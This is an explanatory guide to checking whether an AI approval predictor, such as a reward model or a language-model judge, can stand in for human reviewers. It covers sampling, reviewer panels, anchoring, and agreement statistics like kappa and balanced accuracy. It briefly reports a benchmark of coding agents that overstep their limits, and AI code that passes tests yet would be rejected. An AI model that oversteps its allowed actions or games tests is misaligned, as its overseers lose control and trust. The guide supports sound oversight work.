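# How to Check an AI Approval Predictor Against Human Reviewers

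## What an approval predictor is and what can be checked about it

An approval predictor is a model that estimates whether a human reviewer would accept a given output, such as a code change, a shell command or an answer to a customer. Organisations use these models when machines produce more work than people can read. The predictor's verdict replaces the reviewer's, either on every output or only on the easy ones, with the rest sent to a person, which is called escalation. To check whether the predictor is an adequate substitute, evaluators have to collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs, run the predictor on the same sample and compare the results. The main difficulty is deciding which human verdicts to collect and which comparison to make.

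The idea predates the current models. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed agents that act as their overseer would approve, and in 2017 he and colleagues showed that a learned model of a human observer's approval could help a system learn difficult tasks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had remarked that almost everything ever written is about people doing things and other people having opinions about it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew on this remark to propose that models of human approval and disapproval could be trained on news, fiction, law and advice columns. These models could supply common-sense defaults and constraints for AI systems. Drexler also wanted a system to consult a person when it expected concern but was unsure of approval. Most predictors in use today are narrower, covering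 one kind of output and one group of reviewers.

### Three forms

The oldest of the current forms is the reward model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe it as typically a language model with a single score in place of its text output. Its training data are usually choices: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

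P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The formula gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred if it scores 2 and the other response scores 1, and the same chance if they score −5 and −6. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, training doesn't determine the score at which a response becomes acceptable.

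A reward model can rank outputs, but it can't identify which are acceptable without a fixed reference point or a cut-off chosen using accept-or-reject verdicts. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a system choosing the top-scoring response from many candidates may simply return the least bad of a bad lot. They add a reference point by letting the labeller reject every candidate and fixing the score of that option at zero. A response's score is then the log-odds that the labeller would choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score means "acceptable", and σ of the score estimates the probability of acceptance.

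The usual tests of reward models reveal little of the gap. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top models match annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% of the time on its successor. It criticizes such tests for typically assuming that one response is always better than the others. When two responses are equally good, a model that scores them differently makes a false distinction, and a reviewer making a yes-or-no decision would accept both.

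A language-model judge needs no training on verdicts. The operator writes a prompt containing the task, the output and the standard to apply, and a general-purpose language model returns a verdict. In the set-up of Lukassen and colleagues, the judge reads two answers and six criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, and writes a short explanation that ends in a choice. An approval predictor more often has to grade a single output, as in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, where a reviewer agent decides a coding agent's permission requests in place of a person. The prompt is the judge's only source for the house standard, so a judge may apply a clear standard that differs from the one the reviewers use. Its explanations can help locate the mismatch, but Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, cautions that nobody can guarantee that a language model's account of its own decision is accurate.

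The newest form returns a probability for each allowed answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a description of a situation and one or more questions, each with a finite list of options, and returns a probability distribution over exactly those options, with no free text. The company TypeSafe made the form widely known in September 2026 with a commercial model called Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, presents Jev as a source of fast, structured decisions that software can use directly. Jev takes yes-or-no questions, choices among options and ratings on a scale.

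*GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of a customer who receives a damaged parcel and attaches two photos. The question is what the support agent should do next, and the desired output is a probability for each option: refund 0.64, replace 0.21, escalate 0.11, ask for more information 0.04. The software gives each option a one-letter code and ends the prompt where a language model would write the letter. Tang and Zheng explain that many open models of this type then take the probabilities for the permitted letters and rescale them to sum to one, without generating any text. For an approval predictor, the options might be "accept", "reject" and "ask a person". The operator gets no explanation of the result. Willison notes that if Jev marks something as spam, there is no way to ask it which features of the text were responsible.

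These forms overlap. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts both models with a scoring layer and models that generate written critiques or token probabilities as reward models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classifies reward models as one family within a larger class of fast decision models. Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model, is an ordinary language model with a decision layer in place of its text output.

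How to validate an approval predictor depends more on what it outputs than on what kind of model it is called. Validators can compare an approve-or-reject verdict directly with a human one, but they need to set a cut-off before they can count errors in scores or probabilities. They can also check probabilities for calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, human reviewers will approve about 90% of the outputs to which it gives a 90% chance of approval.

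### Three questions behind one agreement figure

Suppose a vendor reports that its predictor agrees with human reviewers 90% of the time. A buyer might take the figure to mean that the predictor matches what reviewers say, that it matches what they would say after careful study, or that the outputs it accepts are good. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can give almost no support to the others.

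Matching what reviewers say means predicting their behaviour. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) uses classifiers to predict whether maintainers will merge a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code, from signals available when it is submitted. The paper warns against reading those signals as causal explanations of reviewers' decisions. A model of this sort might predict well by learning that small changes usually get merged, without detecting whether the code works. Such a model is fine for sorting a queue of pull requests, but its predictions would be a poor reason to stop reading the code.

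Reviewers hurry, misread things and disagree with one another, so predicting their verdicts is different from predicting what they would say after careful study. Rho and Lee model part of this by assuming that a labeller's choice reflects the quality of the response plus a random term, which makes each recorded choice a noisy proxy for the average preference of the whole population of labellers. Averaging over more labellers reduces the noise but doesn't correct a mistake they all make. If nobody opens the test file, ten quick approvals are little better evidence than one. To correct such a mistake, reviewers need more time, better documents and a chance to argue.

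A predictor's score depends on whose decision serves as the reference verdict, the human decision it is scored against. If the reference is the routine reviewer, the person who would ordinarily do the review, the predictor is marked correct when it misses the same defects as that reviewer and wrong when it catches one the reviewer missed. Using a careful panel as the reference reverses both scores. When the predictor disagrees with a routine reviewer, someone therefore has to examine the case to determine whether the predictor was wrong.

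Whether the output is good is a separate question, since even a careful panel can be wrong. In 2019, Drexler distinguished predicting whether people would approve of certain events from predicting the events themselves. A model of approval may assess the intended consequences of a plan well and miss the unintended ones. Suppose a script clears old records from a database. Its description is sensible and any reviewer would approve it, so the predictor correctly forecasts approval, but the script then deletes records that another service needed.

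Researchers can measure correctness directly when they know the right answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) does this by scoring language-model judges on multiple-choice questions. Most review work has no answer key, and evidence of a mistake arrives late, as a bug report or a complaint, if it arrives at all. Researchers often assume instead that human judgments are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats human evaluation as the ground truth and assumes that human disagreement is either absent or settled by a protocol fixed beforehand. This is a reasonable simplification for the statistics the paper derives, but "correct" then means only "judged correct by humans".

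The careful panel is usually the best available standard for deciding whether to replace human review. It is stricter than routine verdicts, and it doesn't require waiting months for outcomes. The organisation also has to check its routine reviewers against the same panel, because otherwise it can't tell whether the predictor's errors are worse than theirs.

### Two kinds of error

Take a pipeline that yields 1,000 outputs. A careful panel studies every one of them and finds 100 unacceptable. The base rate, meaning the share of outputs that are unacceptable before any review, is therefore 10%. Each output has a verdict from the panel and a verdict from the predictor, so it falls into one of four cells:

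| | Panel accepts | Panel rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor accepts** | correct approval | false approval |
| **Predictor rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the sum of the two "correct" cells divided by 1,000. A program that accepts everything without reading it scores 90%, because it agrees with the panel on all 900 good outputs, but it catches none of the 100 bad ones. Lee and colleagues use the same extreme case to show that a judge's approval rate alone can be uninformative, since a judge that passes everything has a 100% approval rate however good or bad the outputs are. Real predictors rarely accept everything, but Choi and colleagues observe that a judge that accepts most answers may look accurate whenever most answers are correct. Some statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, correct for the agreement that two raters would reach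 by chance.

Much of the literature uses terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the predictor accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The terms are easy to get backwards because a "positive" in medicine usually means a sign of disease, while here it means an acceptable output. Choi and colleagues also track the gap between the share of good outputs accepted and the share of bad outputs accepted, which is zero for the program that accepts everything.

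*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests how well language models answer legal questions about statutes. Two of its authors rated a model's answers using the official answer and the relevant documents, and a language-model judge graded the same answers. The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of them. The judge rejected 10.8% of all answers when the humans had accepted them, and accepted 0.9% when the humans had rejected them. The paper attributes this to the judge being stricter than the humans, since it may fail an answer for being underspecified even when its facts are right. If the two error rates were swapped, agreement would still be 88.3%, but the judge would accept more than a quarter of the answers the humans rejected.

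The same error count gives different percentages depending on the denominator. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the legal judge made 9 false approvals, which is 0.9% of all answers, 3.2% of the 280 that the humans called incorrect, and 1.4% of the 621 that the judge accepted. The 3.2% measures how well the judge catches bad answers. Anyone relying on the accepted answers needs the 1.4%, which changes with the proportion of bad answers in the full set. If the judge kept accepting 3.2% of bad answers and rejecting 15% of good ones, as it did here, about 0.4% of accepted answers would be bad when 10% of all answers were bad, and about 3.6% when half were. A predictor validated on one stream of work can therefore have a much higher share of bad answers among those it accepts on another, even if the predictor itself hasn't changed.

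The two errors also have different costs. In the running example, a false approval costs $500, because a bad output goes into use and somebody has to find it and repair the damage. A false rejection costs $20, the price of redoing work that was fine, so one false approval costs as much as 25 false rejections. These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely by task. A wrongly approved command on a production server could cost far more than $500, while a wrongly approved product description could cost almost nothing. One human review costs $15, whether the reviewer approves or rejects the output. That pays for a routine reviewer, who can also make either error, and not for the panel's judgement.

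## Collecting the human verdicts to compare with

To build a set of reference verdicts, evaluators draw a sample of outputs, write down what counts as acceptable, and have several reviewers judge each output separately. They then record where the reviewers differed and settle those cases. A poor choice at any of these steps can raise or lower the predictor's score by many points even if the predictor stays the same.

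### Drawing the items

The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs the predictor will be used on. A team that wants to screen its coding agent's changes should sample that agent's recent changes, including the trivial ones. Public benchmarks save the expense of collecting verdicts, but they have their own mix of tasks, so the predictor's error rates on them may not carry over. The team also has to leave out anything it used to train the predictor or tune its prompt, since the predictor will probably do better on those items than on new ones.

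Filtering the outputs before people review them can also distort the result. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, software maintainers reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. METR counted every change that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, METR also showed the maintainers 31 failing changes, covering 27 software issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. METR didn't pick the 31 at random, so the check gives only a rough idea of how much good work the filter removed.

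A random sample may contain few bad outputs, so some evaluators sample equal numbers of the predictor's approvals and rejections. In the running example of 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, suppose the predictor approves 850 and rejects 150, and the panel reads 100 of each. The panel agrees with 97 of the approvals and 50 of the rejections, which is 73.5% agreement over the 200 outputs. Each approval in the sample represents 8.5 outputs in the pipeline, and each rejection represents only 1.5. With those weights, agreement is about 90%, so an evaluator who forgets them will badly underrate the predictor. The estimate of false approvals is also based on only the three approvals the panel disagreed with, so a team that worries mainly about false approvals has to read many more approvals.

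### How many items

An agreement rate from a sample has a margin of error. The usual approximation for a 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of items. At 92% agreement on 100 items the margin is about 5 points either way, so agreement across all outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 97%. That isn't enough to show that the predictor beats a rival that scored 89%. Four times as many items halve the margin, and getting it down to 2 points takes about 700. Having three reviewers read each of 100 items makes the reference verdicts better, but the sample still has 100 items.

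The margin is much wider for bad outputs because there are fewer of them. A random sample of 100 outputs from the running example contains about 10 bad ones. If the predictor rejects 8 of those 10, its catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 94% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the formula above). The panel would have to read about 1,000 outputs to see 100 bad ones.

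### Writing the criteria

The reviewers and the predictor should work from the same written standard. If a language-model judge's prompt forbids new software dependencies and the reviewers' guide doesn't mention them, the judge and the reviewers will tend to disagree whenever a change adds one. Each of those disagreements will count as an error by the predictor.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to measuring agreement, notes that low agreement among annotators can come from vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task. A pilot round helps identify the cause. If two reviewers disagree about an output and adding one sentence to their instructions resolves it, the instructions were too vague.

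*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a thorough way to collect human verdicts, used to compare 54 language-model judges with people at marking answers to questions. The annotators studied model examples, then took part in a pilot of 350 tasks, with quality control on every task, and had to reach 80% accuracy before starting the real work. Three experts then marked each of 1,994 answers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This kind of training makes reviewers more consistent, but it also teaches them all the same reading of the rules, so their agreement is no evidence that the model examples were right.

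The rating scale can also affect how well human and model scores agree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The students used the scales in random order and saw the items shuffled, to limit fatigue and the influence of earlier scores. Overall, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on 0–10.

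The natural question to ask reviewers is whether to accept or reject, because that is the question the predictor will answer in use. If reviewers give scores instead, the evaluator should set the cut-off for acceptance before seeing the predictor's results, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can make the predictor look more accurate than it is. Reviewers can still add details to their verdict. METR's maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as a bug or poor style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

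### Using at least three reviewers

Suppose that each reviewer gives the right verdict 90% of the time. With one reviewer per item, a tenth of the reference verdicts are wrong, and even a flawless predictor loses marks on all of them. With three reviewers whose errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

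The share of wrong reference verdicts falls from 10% to 2.8%. Five reviewers bring it down to 0.9%.

Real reviewers share training, habits and blind spots, so their errors are rarely independent. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single reviewer. If instead 5% of outputs contain a flaw that every reviewer misses, and independent mistakes on the other outputs bring each reviewer's accuracy down to 90%, the majority of three is right 94.2% of the time. Adding more reviewers cannot raise that above 95%.

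*Odds Law* gives the general result. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which the typical voter is more likely wrong than right. It also gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, judged by how much its vote share varies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

γ is the correlation between reviewers' votes. When γ is 0.3, three reviewers are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. When γ is 0.1, a thousand reviewers are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

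*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this effect with AI models as the voters. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. People may share fewer errors than language models, but choosing reviewers with different backgrounds is still safer.

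Many validation studies use fewer than three reviewers. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets that researchers had used to test AI systems for reading eye images. Of these datasets, 17% were labelled by one person, 26% by two and 25% by three or more. The number was missing for the rest.

A single reviewer may also be unusually strict or lenient. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, used three language-model judges to check whether videos supported the claims that an AI search system had drawn from them. Two people then labelled samples of about 100 claims each:

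| Agreement with | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Second annotator | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

All three judges agreed more with the second annotator than with the first. GPT-5.2's gap was nearly 12 points, which chance would not easily produce in samples of this size, but Gemini's 5-point gap could be chance. GPT-5.2 had flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think the judge was stricter about overstatement. But the two annotators labelled different claims, so the first set may have been harder. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both had labelled. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by assigning reviewers to items at random or by having everyone judge the same items.

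### Hiding the predictor's verdict

Reviewers who can see a model's verdict tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a pre-registered experiment in which 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations and marked the themes in each. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The researchers used the majority of five annotators as the reference and scored GPT-4 by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions.

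The suggestions also increased agreement among the annotators. All five applied only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted on screen. An evaluator who looked only at human agreement would therefore have preferred the contaminated labels. The suggestions also didn't save time. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced.

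Some evaluators deliberately show reviewers the AI's verdict to reduce their work. In *RobustMAD* (2026), five experts checked a language-model judge on 370 questions by reading its score and explanation and marking whether they agreed. *RobustMAD* argues that a more demanding procedure would have tired the experts or forced a smaller sample. To limit anchoring (the pull of the first answer a person sees), it used experts who hadn't helped write or refine the questions. They still saw the judge's score before forming their own view, so the agreement rate is probably too high.

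In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's labels only after recording a first judgement. The model found some examples that the annotators had missed, which is a good reason to look at its output eventually. For validation, the evaluator has to keep the first judgements and report the model's agreement with them separately from its agreement with any revised ones.

Reviewers should also work without seeing one another's verdicts, because a reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict no longer judges independently. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of screening for diabetic eye disease in Liberia, two optometrists graded each set of photographs without access to the AI's result, the patient's history or each other's grades.

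### How noisy real acceptance decisions are

The best evidence on how much human reviewers disagree comes from experiments that put the same work through review twice. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran one in 2021, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers picked 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. Had they accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half (50.6%) of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

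The 23.0% figure is slightly too low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. On the other 764, the committees disagreed 26.6% of the time. The organisers later asked the senior reviewers of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way, in 45% they stood by the original decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite verdicts, so even a unanimous verdict can depend on who is on the committee.

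METR's study suggests that code review verdicts contain a lot of noise, though one might expect reviewers to agree more on whether a change works and fits the project than on whether a paper is important enough for a selective conference. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the projects' code, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

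Some of those rejections may have reasons other than noise, since the issues were old, a project's standards can shift, and the maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. With only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The maintainers rated around 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections seem to have been about finishing touches. They also saw several attempts at the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient over time.

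METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human work, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The 68% is the more lasting result for anyone validating a predictor. One maintainer's verdict on a change is an unreliable reference if another maintainer, or the same one a year later, might well decide differently.

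### When both verdicts are defensible

Adding reviewers helps only if one verdict is right, and for some outputs both are reasonable. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts that some annotators had labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label. Carelessness would probably have produced less overlap between annotators who disagreed. They seem to have read the same content but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful, and a majority vote records only the more common threshold.

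Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. They show that forcing raters to pick a single label can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. For example, suppose a code change works but duplicates an existing function. The reviewers think accepting and rejecting it are both reasonable, but the form allows only one answer, so they pick "reject". Judge A would also list both verdicts when allowed, but returns "accept" when limited to one. Judge B would list only "reject". On the forced answers, B matches the reviewers and A doesn't, even though A's full assessment is the same as theirs.

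Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, the judge that looked best on forced answers, where raters must pick one option, performed up to 31% worse on practical jobs, such as deciding which outputs to block, than the judge chosen by the researchers' own method. A preprint of the same work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how much models differ in which option they pick when more than one is reasonable. On one task about fluent writing, the estimated chance that a judge that had answered "not fluent" would also have listed "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the model. The human evidence is weaker because the datasets held only forced answers from people. The researchers simulated what those people would have answered if they could pick more than one option, under a range of assumptions.

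Guerdan and colleagues first recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, raters can tick every verdict they consider reasonable, though this takes them more effort. If an evaluator already has forced answers, collecting both forced answers and all reasonable verdicts for a small subset shows how the two relate. In the experiments, results with 100 such items nearly matched those with full information. If only forced answers are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the judge with the full distribution of human answers instead of the majority. An organisation checking an approval predictor can also report the predictor's agreement with reviewers on clear cases separately, since a mistake there is worse than choosing the less popular answer when reviewers are closely split.

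### Recording and settling disagreements

Evaluators should keep every reviewer's verdict, with an identifier for the reviewer, as well as the final reference verdict. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much disagreement a single pooled label can hide. It re-examines three sets of human ratings in software engineering. In one, six people scored commit messages, the short notes that accompany code changes, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well the message described the change in only 8.5% of cases, and on nearly half of the messages the scores were at least two points apart. The median score doesn't show which messages those were. An accept-or-reject question leaves less room for disagreement than a five-point scale, but pooling the verdicts still hides where reviewers disagreed. Another of the datasets has no rater identities, so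 nobody can tell whether one harsh rater caused much of the disagreement.

A majority vote is the simplest way to settle disagreements. It works poorly when reviewers make one kind of error much more often than the other, such as often passing bad work but rarely rejecting good work. The Dawid–Skene method uses the pattern of everyone's answers to estimate each reviewer's error rate for each type of item. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators whose errors depended on the true category. A majority vote recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1%. Weighting annotators by their overall reliability did no better than a plain majority vote. The standard Dawid–Skene model assumes that reviewers err independently once the true answer is fixed, so it won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

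Voting also ignores the reviewers' reasons. In some of the NeurIPS disagreements, one committee found a flawed proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. On a panel of three, the one reviewer who finds a real bug loses two to one. Adjudication handles this better, because the reviewers discuss the case or a senior colleague reads their reasons and decides. In the Liberian study, a senior eye specialist decided whenever the two optometrists disagreed. The most senior or most confident person can dominate a discussion, so the original verdicts should stay on record.

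The choice of cases to adjudicate can bias the result. To save money, some studies adjudicate only the cases where the predictor and a human disagree. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, for example, accepted the shared grade without adjudication for many images on which the algorithm and the regional grader agreed. Under this method, when both make the same error, it counts as correct. Suppose a predictor and a reviewer agree on 900 of 1,000 outputs but are both wrong on 30 of those. An adjudicator examines the other 100 and sides with the predictor on 60. The predictor appears to make 40 errors (96% accuracy) but actually makes 70 (93%).

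It is safer to adjudicate every case on which the human reviewers disagree, whatever the predictor's verdict, and a random sample of the cases on which they were unanimous. The adjudicator shouldn't know the predictor's verdict. If the adjudicator finds errors in the unanimous sample, the reviewers share a blind spot, and the evaluator can estimate how many wrong reference verdicts it has caused.

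## Measuring how often predictor and reviewers agree

After the panel settles its verdicts, the evaluator runs the predictor on the same outputs and calculates percent agreement, the share on which the predictor and the panel agree. This measure is easy to understand, but it barely distinguishes a good predictor from a poor one when most outputs are acceptable.

In the running example of 900 good outputs and 100 bad ones, suppose predictor X approves 880 good outputs and 60 bad ones, while predictor Y approves 830 good and 10 bad. X matches the panel on the 880 good outputs it approves and the 40 bad ones it rejects, and Y matches it on 830 and 90. Both therefore agree with the panel 92% of the time, even though X makes six times as many false approvals. Their agreement rate is only two points higher than that of the program that approves everything unread.

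### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that discounts the agreement two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the percent agreement, written as a fraction, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, the evaluator keeps each rater's approval rate and assumes their verdicts are independent. The panel approves 90% of outputs and X approves 94%, so by chance both would approve 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6% of outputs and both would reject 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6%. Adding these gives a p_e of 85.2%. X's kappa is then (0.920 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.46.

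Y approves only 84% of outputs, so its chance agreement is lower, at 77.2%, and its kappa is 0.65. For the program that approves everything, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa suits the simplest validation, in which the predictor and the panel each give every output one of a few unordered verdicts. It needs a larger sample than percent agreement does. With a random sample of 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error would be roughly ±0.3 for X and ±0.2 for Y, so a study of that size could easily fail to distinguish them. With 1,000 outputs, the margins shrink to about ±0.10 and ±0.07.

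Those margins assume that the outputs are independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that verdicts often come in clusters, because one misreading can affect several verdicts on the same piece of work. If a coding agent produced five changes for each task, the evaluator should estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, each with all five changes, and recalculating kappa each time.

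### How the base rate moves kappa

Kappa also changes with the share of bad outputs. Suppose X always rejects 2.2% of good outputs and approves 60% of bad ones, while Y always rejects 7.8% and approves 10%. These are their error rates in the running example. Only the mix of outputs changes:

| Share of outputs that are bad | X: agreement | X: kappa | Y: agreement | Y: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
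| 1% | 97.2% | 0.21 | 92.2% | 0.17 |
| 10% | 92.0% | 0.46 | 92.0% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 68.9% | 0.38 | 91.1% | 0.82 |

Y's kappa ranges from 0.17 to 0.82 even though the predictor doesn't change. At a base rate of 1%, X has the higher kappa because almost all the outputs are good and X wrongly rejects fewer of them. An evaluator therefore can't compare kappas from two samples without knowing the base rate in each.

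When nearly all ratings fall into one category, kappa can be low even though agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts agreed 99.0% of the time on one question about a set of 200 model responses, yet their average kappa was 0.17. They chose one of the possible answers 99.3% of the time, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance.

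Many researchers blame the statistic for such results. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compares a judge based on Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for file-reading violations, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the paradox.

A low kappa is still informative. Suppose humans flag two runs out of 100 and the judge flags two different ones. They agree on 96% of runs, but kappa is −0.02 and the judge has missed every violation. When both raters flag only a handful of cases, a negative kappa usually means that they flagged none in common. Two violations are too few to show whether the judge is reliable, even with 96% agreement, so the evaluator needs more bad outputs to test it on.

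### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid the paradox. It uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term. For two possible verdicts,

p_e = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the average of the two raters' approval rates. This term is largest, at 0.5, when half of the verdicts are approvals, and it falls towards zero as one verdict takes over. Kappa's chance term moves the other way.

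*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) shows that kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions. Four AI systems looked for a certain kind of loan condition in company filings. The researchers then changed the rule for which documents counted, which raised the estimated share of positive cases from about 22% to about 25%. Kappa rose for all six pairs of systems, while AC1 fell for all six. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.016, but someone reporting only kappa would have concluded that agreement had improved, and someone reporting only AC1 would have concluded that it had worsened.

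AC1 has a more serious drawback for approval predictors:

| | X | Y | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Bad outputs approved | 60% | 10% | 100% |
| Good outputs rejected | 2.2% | 7.8% | 0% |

A program that doesn't read the outputs gets an AC1 of 0.89, and X scores slightly higher than Y. Alongside kappa, AC1 can help describe how consistently human annotators apply a label that is nearly always the same, but it is a poor test of whether a predictor can find rare bad outputs. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and relies on raw agreement, AC1 and a coefficient called PABAK. With two possible verdicts, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus one, so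 it gives no information beyond that rate.

### Balanced accuracy and the two error rates

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good outputs that the predictor approves and the share of bad outputs that it rejects. For X that is (97.8% + 40%) / 2, or about 69%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing between judges because it doesn't depend on the base rate. That holds as long as the error rates for good and bad outputs each stay the same. If a new stream of work contains subtler defects, the predictor will miss more of them and balanced accuracy will fall.

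Balanced accuracy carries the same information as Youden's J, the share of good outputs approved minus the share of bad outputs approved. Choi and colleagues track this difference. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two systems is, on average, the real difference multiplied by J. If one coding agent's share of acceptable outputs is 10 points higher than another's, the average measured difference will be 3.8 points with X, which has a J of 0.38, and 8.2 points with Y, which has a J of 0.82.

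In one of Collot and colleagues' cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and, calculated from the same counts, higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). A has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. That may be right for comparing models, which is their purpose, but a team that has to deal with the false alarms could reasonably choose B.

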